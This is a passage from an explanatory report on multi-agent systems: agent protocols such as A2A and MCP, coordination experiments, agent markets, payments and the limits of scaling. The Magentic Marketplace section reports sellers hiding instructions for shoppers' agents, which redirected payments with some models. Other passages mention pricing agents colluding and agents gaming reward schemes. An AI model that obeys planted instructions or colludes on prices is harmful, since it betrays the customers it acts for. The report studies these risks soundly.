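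Matching agents by ability is still the weakest part of discovery. A2A does not define what any skill means. One firm may call C's work "document parsing" and another "filing extraction", so A's language model has to judge whether the two terms mean the same thing. Jimenez and colleagues compared 15 mechanisms and found no common standard for finding an agent by what it can do. This is a serious problem for a patchwork AGI, especially when the right agent has only just joined the network.

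### Messages, tasks and tools

A2A defines four kinds of object: Agent Cards, Messages, Tasks and Artifacts. A Message carries text, files or structured data. A Task is a unit of work with its own number, history and current state. An Artifact is what the task produces, such as a document or a table. The first part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains these objects for programmers.

A task starts as submitted and then moves to working. It can pause because the agent needs more input or needs authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A ninth state, "unspecified", exists only for technical reasons.

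The agent that does the work stays opaque, meaning that the client cannot see its model, memory, tools or plan. This lets a company such as B's owner sell searches without showing competitors how B carries them out.

MCP connects an agent to its tools. Without it, a developer would have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and tool. With MCP, the owner of a database puts an MCP server in front of it, a program that lists the available operations and the inputs each one needs. Any agent that supports MCP can then read the list, request an operation and receive the result. In July 2026, MCP underwent what *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls its largest revision since launch. The revision made MCP stateless, which means a server no longer has to remember a client's earlier requests, so its owner can more easily spread heavy traffic over many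 machines.

With both protocols in place, the financial report could proceed as follows:

1. A downloads B's card, checks the signature and sends a Message: find this company's last three annual filings and the past month's market news.
2. B creates a Task, returns its number and changes the state to working. It uses MCP to query a search engine and a database of filings. A sees the change of state but not the queries.
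3. B attaches the filings and news as Artifacts and marks the task completed.
4. A sends the filings to C in a new Message. C discovers that the company changed the end of its financial year, so it pauses the task and asks which twelve months to use. A answers within the same task, and C returns revenue and net income as structured data.
5. A sends the figures and the market news to D. D wants share prices from a paid service and pauses the task for authorisation. A can grant access, refuse, or pass the question to its owner.
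6. D uses a code tool to calculate the trends and returns them. A writes the summary.

In step 5, A should send any password through a separate secure channel. If D had passed part of the job to a fifth agent, a password in an ordinary message would be visible to every agent along the chain. Permission for one step does not automatically cover the next.

D's calculation might take an hour, and by default A's request would stay open throughout. A can ask for an immediate reply instead and then check the task's state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give D an address to notify. Once D marks the task completed, A cannot reopen it, so if A later notices a wrong figure, it has to start a new task.

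The protocol carries the words "net income" but doesn't define them, so C was right to ask about the financial year. Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues propose two further layers in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026), one to standardise types of message and one to establish their meaning. When agents used an agreed description of the data to clear up ambiguous requests, they were 13 to 72 percentage points more accurate than when they guessed. For tasks that amounted to filling in a form, however, the agreed description gave no improvement over exchanging a question and an answer.

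### Shared memory and checking the results

B, C and D cannot see one another's work. A2A lets A label their tasks as belonging to the same project, but it gives them no shared memory, so each knows only what A forwards. Suppose B notes that the company later corrected its 2024 accounts. If A leaves out that note, D will calculate a trend from the wrong number, even though the right one was available elsewhere in the network. A could avoid this by forwarding everything, but the messages would be longer and each firm would see what the others supplied.

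No protocol checks the final work either. "Completed" is B's own report that it has finished. Free tools can test whether an agent follows A2A correctly, but they examine the form of its messages, and a well-formed message can contain a false figure.

A has to check the results itself, and some are much easier to check than others. It can compare a few of C's figures with the filings and, if D supplies its code, run the code again. To find out whether B missed an important news story, A might have to repeat most of the search. A could also hire a second agent for the same task and compare the two results, though two agents built on the same model may make the same mistake.

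A reliable history would help A choose better partners. NANDA lets an auditor certify, for example, that C extracts figures accurately. But *TessIndex* (2026), a proposal for a fuller identity record, argues that NANDA does not fully specify who owns an agent, how to combine its ratings or which of its past tasks someone has verified. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to find out where, because a request may pass through A2A, an agent and several MCP servers, each of which keeps a separate log.

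### Three ways to organise the work

In the example so far, A is a central orchestrator. It holds all the results and can detect when the job is finished. It is also a bottleneck, and if it misinterprets the request, the other agents work on the wrong thing. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a digital coordinator can deal directly with far more participants than a human manager can, so a large group may not need many levels of management.

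The agents could also deal with each other as peers, with B sending the filings straight to C and C sending its figures to D. A2A allows this, since an agent that receives tasks can also give them out. Working this way saves a step and removes the bottleneck, but no agent is responsible for noticing that the work has stalled. According to *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), agents left to negotiate freely may hand a task back and forth, each waiting for the other to confirm, or fail to recognise that it is done. In one test, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a cinema trip. When they exchanged only their choices and reasons, at most 35% agreed, even when every agent could talk to every other.

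A third possibility is for the agents to coordinate without addressing one another. Zhu notes that they can do this by changing the environment they share. B would put filings in a shared folder, C would add a table of figures whenever a new filing appeared, and D would look for new tables. Biologists call this stigmergy, and the standard example is ants following scent trails left by other ants. Coding agents can work this way on a shared body of code, where one agent can learn what to repair from another's failing test. The standard file AGENTS.md, in which a software project records its conventions and instructions for agents, serves a similar purpose.

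Shared workspaces suit groups whose members change, because a new agent only has to read what is there. If C dropped out halfway through, another document reader could continue from the same folder. But two agents may edit the same file at once, and a single false entry can mislead every agent that reads it. Agents with different owners also need someone to host the workspace and decide who may write in it, which brings back some central control.

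A real system can mix all three. A might assign the first tasks and set the deadline, let C and D agree on the format of the figures, and have all the agents save their results in one folder.

### A fishing simulation

Agents that share a message format can still all make the same bad choice at the same time. In *How to Build Internet-Scale Agents*, Ayush Chopra of MIT gives the example of navigation apps that send every driver down the same side road. His group's Ripple Effect Protocol is meant for such cases. Each agent tells its neighbours its decision and how that decision would change if conditions changed, for example "we will keep our fleet small if others do the same".

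A program running beside each agent combines the signals it receives into a few quantities that guide the agent's next decision. In simplified form, the update for agent *i* in round *t* is

θ*ᵢ*(*t* + 1) = θ*ᵢ*(*t*) + Agg[*sⱼ*(*t*)]

Here θ*ᵢ* is agent *i*'s current estimate of those quantities, *sⱼ* is the signal from each neighbour *j*, and Agg is the rule for combining the signals. The rule can be a weighted average if the signals are numbers, but if they are sentences, a language model combines them.

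The group tested this on Fishbanks, a game that MIT has used with human teams for over thirty years. Each round, every company decides how many boats to send out. More boats bring in more profit, but the fish recover slowly, and human teams usually destroy the stock within five or six rounds. In the version that *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes, six identical AI agents each tried to maximise their own catch over 35 rounds. They shared their decisions and reasoning in both conditions, and in one they also used the Ripple Effect Protocol.

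Both groups overfished at once, and the stock fell from about 2,500 to below 200. After that the results diverged:

| | Decisions and reasoning only | With Ripple Effect signals |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock after the crash | Stayed at 29 | Recovered to 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Without the signals, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, and a surge in fishing by one agent was enough to undo a recovery. With the signals, the agents cut back together, caught 30% more fish and earned 74% more, though the stock still recovered to little more than a quarter of its starting level.

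An earlier version in Chopra and colleagues' 2025 paper had 12 agents and eight seasons, with results averaged over five runs. The signals kept the fish stock above a critical level for two more seasons, but it still declined eventually. The signals therefore appear to have helped, but may not solve overfishing.

Chopra calls the condition without signals "A2A", but he means a style of coordination in which agents exchange decisions and reasons. Agents could also send Ripple Effect signals over the A2A protocol, so the experiment does not reveal a fault in it. It is also hard to tell which part of the addition helped. In the 2025 paper's fishing game, the program updated a "sustainable quota", so the designers had already told the agents what they needed to agree on. In an open network, there may be nobody who knows that in advance.

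Chopra also concludes that better reasoning does not fix coordination. The experiments do not test this, because they compare ways of interacting rather than weaker and stronger models. The 2025 paper used only Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The agents also had no reason to lie, and Chopra and colleagues assume that nobody sends false signals. In a real fishery, a company could promise restraint, wait for its rivals to hold back, and then send out every boat.

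The group's other main test suggests how much a central orchestrator would add. In the Beer Game, four firms in a supply chain each see only their own stock and their neighbours' orders, and small changes in demand grow into large swings. Ripple Effect signals cut the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251. Chopra later calculated that a controller with complete information could have cut it to $2,619. If both figures come from the same set-up, the signals achieved about two-thirds of the possible saving without a central controller.

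### Who governs the protocols and who uses them

Companies created both main protocols, and a neutral foundation now hosts them. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation formed the Agentic AI Foundation, with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. MCP moved there, and its existing maintainers stayed in charge, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. The first stable version of A2A followed in March 2026, and A2A joined MCP in the new foundation in August 2026.

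It matters who controls these decisions, because a change can cut agents off from each other. An agent that supports only the previous version of A2A cannot work with one that supports only version 1.0. Owners can avoid this by having their agents support both versions.

More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers run A2A agents on their cloud services. As with AGNTCY, this support does not show how often agents from different companies work together.

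The clearest case of agents with different owners working together is on phones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers through A2A. A user can ask the assistant to start a WeChat call, which requires two authorisations. The foundation also lists supply chains and financial services among the industries using A2A, but gives no count of tasks that pass between companies. Payment is still handled separately, and Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a payment protocol to run alongside A2A.

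In the WeChat case, two large companies made an arrangement in advance, so the assistant did not have to find an unfamiliar partner and decide whether to trust it. Official work on discovery is also starting with partners that already know each other. In October 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's basic standards, approved a working group on agent discovery. Its charter, *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers local networks, single organisations, and parties that already have a relationship. At least in the first phase, it excludes searching the wider internet, choosing an agent by its abilities, managing identities and evaluating trust. The travel assistant that needs a ferry could use the resulting standard to ask a ferry company which agents it runs, but would need another way to discover that the company exists.

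## How prices, auctions and contracts could coordinate agents

Agent protocols let one agent find another and hand it a task, but they do not determine which agent should get the task or how much it should be paid. If one company owns all the agents, its orchestrator can decide, but in an internet of agents nobody has the authority to assign work to everyone. The main candidate for dividing the work is a market, in which agents offer work at a price and others choose whether to buy it.

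### Why agents would trade

A frontier model, one of the most capable available, can extract figures from company filings, but a much smaller model trained for that job may do it equally well at a fraction of the computing cost. The smaller model's owner may also have something the buyer lacks, such as a database licence. Trade can be worthwhile even when one agent is better at everything, because its computing time is limited. It gains by doing the work where its lead is largest, which economists call its comparative advantage, and buying the rest.

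Trade also makes use of scattered knowledge. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central authority can collect all the facts an economy depends on, because each person knows only a few of them and they keep changing. Prices make it unnecessary to collect them. In one of Hayek's examples, the price of tin rises because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Manufacturers then use less tin without having to know which happened.

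A network of agents has a similar problem. Only the owner of a document-reading agent knows how busy its machines are tonight. If they are nearly full, the owner can raise the price, and customers whose work is not urgent will wait. An orchestrator would need constant reports from every firm to achieve the same result, and firms often have reasons to keep such information private.

### When delegating is worth the cost

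If prices work so well, it is puzzling that companies exist, since managers assign tasks to employees without holding an auction. The economist Ronald Coase explained this in 1937 by pointing out that using a market is itself costly. Transaction costs are what it costs to find a partner, agree on terms and check the work. An agent should delegate a task only if

*p* + *s* + *b* + *v* < *h*

where *p* is the partner's price, *s* the cost of searching, *b* the cost of bargaining, *v* the cost of verifying the result, and *h* the cost of doing the task in-house.

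Suppose the investment adviser's agent, A, needs figures from 40 filings and could extract them itself for $4.00. The document reader, C, charges $2.50, so hiring C seems to save A $1.50. The table shows A's full costs when it has to find C and negotiate from scratch, and when it can use a directory and a standard contract.

| | From scratch | With a directory and standard contract |
|---|---|---|
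| C's price | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Searching | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| Bargaining | $0.30 | $0.05 |
| Checking the figures | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | $4.20 | $3.60 |
| Doing it in-house | $4.00 | $4.00 |

A should do the work itself in the first case and hire C in the second. But if one job in ten comes back unusable and A has to redo it, the average cost rises by another 40 cents, and A no longer gains anything by delegating.

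If A hires C a hundred times, it has to search and negotiate only once, but it must keep checking the figures until it has good reason to trust C. Agents may therefore prefer regular partners to a new auction for every task. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework called COALESCE, in which an agent splits up its task, estimates what each part would cost internally and externally, and outsources the parts that others can do more cheaply or reliably.

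### The "Coasean singularity"

AI agents could very cheaply find prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor whether the other side keeps to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could therefore reduce transaction costs dramatically and change what firms do themselves and what they buy. Agents would also make worthwhile some transactions that nobody would have attempted before.

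Agents could bargain for longer than people do. People usually want to finish a negotiation because it takes up their time, but an agent is limited mainly by computing power. In January 2026, for example, an agent could start negotiating with many landlords at once for a holiday rental in summer 2027.

Cheap agents might also make better market rules practical. In the deferred acceptance procedure, which economists have known since 1962, job seekers apply to their first choice. Each employer keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. An employer can later drop someone it has kept if a better applicant arrives. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their current matches. The procedure requires people to rank their options, which is impractical with thousands of jobs. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent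 could work out the ranking from a description in ordinary language.

However, cheap communication can flood a market with messages. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, every applicant has a reason to send hundreds. Employers then spend more on screening, and a careful letter no longer shows real interest. A's search could cause the same problem. If A saves 35 cents by asking 200 firms for a quote, and each firm spends one cent reading the request, the network as a whole loses $1.65.

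One remedy is to charge for contact. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social media sites might charge for each post, and note that the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI programs for reading their pages. Such charges restore part of the transaction cost that agents removed and make the sender pay it.

Lower search costs may not make prices converge either. Large price differences persisted after the internet arrived, though many economists had expected it to narrow them. Sellers may also respond to clever shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues consider the overall effect on welfare an open empirical question. Their argument is strongest for searching and bargaining. Agents can easily check some results, such as whether a parcel arrived on time, but checking was A's largest transaction cost, and neither the directory nor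 the standard contract reduced it.

### Virtual Agent Economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* is about what kind of market people should want. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade. It classifies these economies by their origin and by how easily they and the human economy affect each other.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents simply join the existing economy | A partial barrier arises by accident, for example because agents and people find it hard to pay each other |
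| Intentional | Designers build a market and control its links with the outside | Designers build a sealed market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an agent economy that arises without deliberate design and is highly permeable, meaning closely connected to the human economy. They worry most that a crisis among agents could spread to everyone else. Automated trading programs are thought to have contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread of such a crisis, but a completely sealed economy would be useless because nothing of value could leave it. No single company or government can set how permeable the agent economy is, because that depends on what all of them do.

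One proposal for sharing scarce resources is an auction based on the work of philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of an artificial currency, which their agents use to bid for resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The aim is to pass Dworkin's envy test, which requires that no user prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

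Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent buys computing time for 70, leaving her 30, and Ben's buys access to a dataset for 60, leaving him 40. The result passes if neither user would swap their purchase and remaining credits for the other's. With equal starting credits, the result depends on what each user wants.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets do not make the agents equally skilled. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows how much this can matter. For a week, Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents negotiated in ordinary language without consulting their owners. In the version that people later honored by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

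Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. But participants gave the two models' deals nearly identical ratings for fairness, which suggests that people with weaker agents may not notice they are getting worse deals. The participants were colleagues with little at stake, so the experiment cannot show how large the gap would be between competing companies.

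The proposal also gives people without agents no say in the auction, and someone who creates many false identities could collect many budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", adapting an idea of the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A public body would choose a goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, and agents would earn rewards through the market for contributing to it. This could direct many agents towards the goal without a central planner assigning each task. Critics of mission-led policy, whom they cite, say that it oversimplifies complex problems, relies too much on direction from the top, gives too few groups a say, favours chosen industries and has unintended effects. Agents may also find ways to earn the reward without advancing the mission. For example, a scheme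 that pays for each tonne of plastic collected might reward someone for dumping plastic and collecting it again.

A mission economy would also need to divide the payment. If one agent delivers a result with help from three others, the customer may see only that agent. Tomašev and colleagues want credit to pass back along the chain of agents in proportion to what each contributed.

### Economy of Minds

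Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, tested a simple way of passing credit back. All their agents run on the same language model. Each agent has one prompt describing when it should act and another telling it what to do, as well as a fixed bid and a sum of money. A task proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent examines the current state of the work and decides whether its condition applies. A verifier might wait until there is a solution to check.
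2. Among the agents whose condition applies, the one with the highest bid wins the right to act.
3. The winner takes one step, such as adding a calculation, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first winner pays the "house", which is the system itself.
4. If the step earns a reward, for example because it completes a correct answer, the winner keeps the reward.
5. A new auction begins, and the process repeats until the task ends.

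If the winner bids *b* and earns a reward *r*, its wealth changes by *r* − *b* and the previous winner's wealth rises by *b*. Suppose a planner, an executor and a verifier act in turn, and a correct answer is worth 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 to the house | 5 from the executor | +3 |
| Executor | 5 to the planner | 7 from the verifier | +2 |
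| Verifier | 7 to the executor | 10 as the reward | +3 |

An agent can therefore make money without producing the final answer, if it leaves the work in a state that another agent will pay to take over. If the answer were wrong, the verifier would lose 7 and the other two would still profit, even if the planner had made the mistake. The loss reaches the planner only if the verifier goes bankrupt and nobody replaces it, in which case the executor loses its income and eventually the planner does too.

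Between tasks, every agent pays rent, and the system removes any agent whose wealth has fallen below zero. The replacements are either variations on rich agents or attempts to correct bankrupt ones. A newcomer bids slightly more than any rival in the first auction it can enter, which guarantees it at least one trial. The payment rule comes from earlier work, including the "Hayek machine" that the computer scientist Eric Baum built from simple rules in the 1990s.

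Qi and colleagues limited each agent, for example to one tool or short outputs. They compared the group with "complete" agents that could attempt the whole task.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Complete-agent baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% correct on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% |
| Questions about company filings | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% to 50.0% |
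| Open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run |
| Chip design (energy use × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 |
| Planning data transfers (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 |

The economy beat the complete agents on average in four of the five tasks. In mathematics, the group improved a great deal from its starting score of 15.9%, but only its best run beat a single agent that could work without the limits.

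Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time to see which mattered in the test on company filings. The average score fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% without new agents modelled on rich ones, and to 26.0% without new agents that tried to correct earlier failures. Adding new agents therefore contributed more than the auctions did.

Another test on the same questions added a generalist with access to all four tools. The generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single agent, while the specialists continued to spread. This supports the idea that specialists can compete successfully in a market, at least against a generalist that runs on the same model.

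Economy of Minds leaves out most of what makes real markets difficult. One team wrote the rules, enforced the payments and supplied the reward, so no agent had to find a partner, negotiate or worry about fraud. For the final tests, the team froze the population; bids still determined which agent acted, but no money changed hands. The experiment is good evidence that payments can train a group of agents to divide work, but it does not test whether agents with different owners would trade successfully.

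### Agents as shoppers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led experiment, was closer to ordinary trade. It simulated a market in which 100 agents shopped on behalf of customers and 300 represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted up to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search for businesses, ask questions, receive proposals and pay.

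An order that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the average price was $20, a customer who paid $18 would gain $22 from an order that met every requirement, but would lose $18 if they required outdoor seating and the restaurant had none. Bansal and colleagues added up these gains and losses across all customers.

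When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Results were worse with ordinary keyword search, but the commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements. Talking to the businesses' agents evidently gave them useful information.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

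The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, doing so in 60% to 100% of cases depending on the model and the market. In the lowest case, GPT-4.1 chose the third proposal only 13.3% of the time. In such a market, a business gains more by replying quickly than by offering a better price, and prices can't coordinate buyers and sellers as Hayek described if buyers don't compare them.

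These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the agents could not learn from previous purchases. Better models, or a rule that makes buyers wait for several proposals, might remove much of the problem.

### Poor quality and collusion

Comparing prices helps a buyer only if it can judge what it is buying. Suppose half the document-reading agents on the market are careful and half are careless, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Careful work is worth $4 to a buyer and costs $3 to produce. Careless work is worth $1 and costs 50 cents. A buyer who expects an even mix will pay no more than $2.50, so the careful agents leave and only careless work remains for sale. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for second-hand cars as his example.

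Some sellers will also lie. In one part of the Magentic experiment, businesses invented awards and reviews or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden instructions often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

Signed records of past work, such as the certified claims that NANDA supports, can help buyers choose. Tomašev and colleagues point out that such a record is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it.

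A contract that makes sellers pay for bad work is another remedy. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets in which four expert agents compete for four customers who cannot judge the service. It includes liability only in the one-off version of the market, on the grounds that liability solves the problem in that version. Outside a simulation, liability works only if someone can later prove that the work was bad and find an owner who can pay.

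Collusion distorts prices even when quality is easy to check. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on pricing programs by the economist Emilio Calvano and others. In simulations that Calvano's group published in 2020, simple learning programs that set prices for competing sellers learned to keep them above the competitive level. The programs exchanged no messages, but responded to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own.

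Agents in an open network can also talk to each other. In the Ripple Effect Protocol's fishing game, a signal such as "we will keep our fleet small if others do the same" helped the fish recover. Between competing sellers, a similar promise to limit supply is an offer to form a cartel. New sellers could undercut the cartel, but they may be less likely to if they run on the same model as its members and arrive at the same pricing strategy.

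### How much agents pay one another in 2026

Several payment standards for agents are already available. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation company TRM Labs, compares four:

- **AP2**, from Google, verifies that a user authorised an agent's purchase.
- **ACP**, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from merchants during a conversation with an AI assistant.
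- **MPP**, from Stripe and Tempo, handles payments between machines for services such as computing.
- **x402**, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, makes payment part of a web request.

With x402, an agent requests a resource and the server replies with a price. The agent sends a signed authorisation, and a third party called a facilitator records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and covers the transaction fee. Payments are nearly always in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. This method suits payments of a few cents because card networks charge fixed fees that can exceed the value of a very small purchase.

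Because these payments are public, researchers can count them. On the blockchain Base, users had made about 1,500 such payments by the middle of 2025. Just over a year later, the total had passed 138 million, and over 87% of the payments were for less than ten cents. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports these figures from the analytics company Chainalysis, whose head of research expects the growth to continue.

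However, the count is a poor measure of real demand. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of those may be a legitimate company's internal transfers, but they are not independent purchases. Because facilitators pay the fees, anyone can inflate the count almost for free.

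Ling and colleagues conclude that independent payments totalled between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because they could not identify most of the recipients, and the lower figure includes only payments to services they could name. Few sellers seem to be active, either. The more than 25,000 listings in the main catalogue led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

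Blockchain records don't show whether a payment came from an AI agent or a person's ordinary script, so Hodge looked for agent-like behaviour in x402 payments on three blockchains. He removed self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which reduced the total from $52.7 million to $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, seemed to come from agents. The test may miss agents that repeatedly buy one service at a fixed price. Hodge estimates the agents' spending in 2026 at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month. For comparison, agents acting for 69 Anthropic employees traded just over $4,000 worth of goods in a week.

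Agents that shop for people are much busier. Alipay's AI payment service had passed 120 million transactions by February 2026, according to Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*. Most came through Alibaba's Qwen assistant, which let people order from Alibaba's Taobao service. This shows that people will let an assistant make purchases, but one large company runs both the assistant and the shop, so it isn't an example of independent agents hiring each other.

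Independent agents also have no agreed way to settle payment disputes. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* notes that card industry rules assume one clear order and a human buyer. If one agent pays a second, which pays a third, and the work turns out to be worthless, there is no established procedure for recovering the money.

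## Why a larger group of agents is not always more capable

Protocols let agents join a network, and markets can reward them for joining, but a network does not necessarily become more capable as it grows. Some work has to happen in a fixed order, so extra agents don't speed it up. Agents built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Each agent also spends time keeping track of the others. We can use simple mathematics to roughly estimate how much each of these problems can hold a group back.

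### Work that agents cannot split

Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours. Planning the work and merging the results take one hour, and the other nine go to parts that don't depend on each other. Nine agents can finish those parts in one hour, so the whole job takes two hours. Ninety agents can finish them in six minutes, but the job still takes an hour and six minutes. Adding more agents can never make the job more than ten times faster than it was with one, because the planning and merging still take an hour.

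The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. If agents can split a share *p* of the work, then *n* agents speed up the job by a factor of

*S*(*n*) = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

As *n* grows, *p*/*n* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

| Number of agents | Half the work can be split | 90% can be split | 95% can be split |
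|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times faster | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Limit | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared the law with the speed of small teams of coding agents. Even the teams with the most divisible work sped up less than the law predicts. The law does not account for agents misunderstanding each other or spending time on messages. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) multiplies the number of agents in the law by an efficiency term, *E*. If *E* is 0.5, ten agents speed up the ten-hour job only as much as five perfectly efficient agents would, by a factor of 3.6 instead of 5.3.

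Cost usually sets a lower limit than Amdahl's law does. Suppose each extra multiple of one agent's speed is worth $10 to a customer, and each agent costs $1. If the agents are perfectly efficient, the best number for the ten-hour job is 21, which would finish it seven times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents would finish it 9.2 times as fast, but the customer would pay $79 more for extra speed worth about $22.

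Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. On a larger job, a hundred agents working for nine hours could complete 900 hours of divisible work, perhaps with the same hour of planning and merging. This point is known as Gustafson's law. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI and argues that agents let people do more routine work in the same time, but do not speed up new kinds of work that depend on human judgment. An internet of agents could therefore complete a huge number of separate jobs and still be only a little faster than one agent at some of them.

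Better tools can let agents split up a larger share of their work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, describes engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. They have to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually several times, so no number of engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Such tools may not help with other problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some problems, including predicting certain physical systems, are inherently sequential.

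Amdahl's law also describes only speed. Given enough time, one capable agent could do the same job alone, so the law gives no reason to expect a group to do things its members cannot.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

A group might be more accurate than its members, because their errors can cancel out. Suppose an investment adviser asks *n* agents to forecast a company's revenue and takes the average. Each agent's error has the same variance σ², a measure of how large its errors typically are, and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1 they are always wrong in the same way. The variance of the average is

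(1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] = σ² × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The first term in the square brackets on the left comes from each agent's own error, and the second from the errors that pairs of agents share. The fraction of the variance that remains is therefore *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. Adding agents shrinks (1 − *r*)/*n* but does not change *r*.

Suppose the errors of copies of one model have a correlation of 0.8, and the errors of different but equally accurate models have a correlation of 0.4. Averaging the answers of ten copies leaves 82% of a single copy's error variance, and averaging a million copies leaves 80%. Averaging two different models leaves only 70%. In this example, adding one different model reduces the variance more than adding any number of copies. If the other model were much less accurate, however, including it could make the average worse.

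Different models are less independent than this suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. He compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent voters that would carry as much information as *n* correlated ones is

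*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.391 between their errors, nine models are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote scored 0.2 percentage points higher than the best single model on this set of questions, but 6.5 and 2.5 points lower on two other sets.

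Forecasting errors can be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth 2.1.

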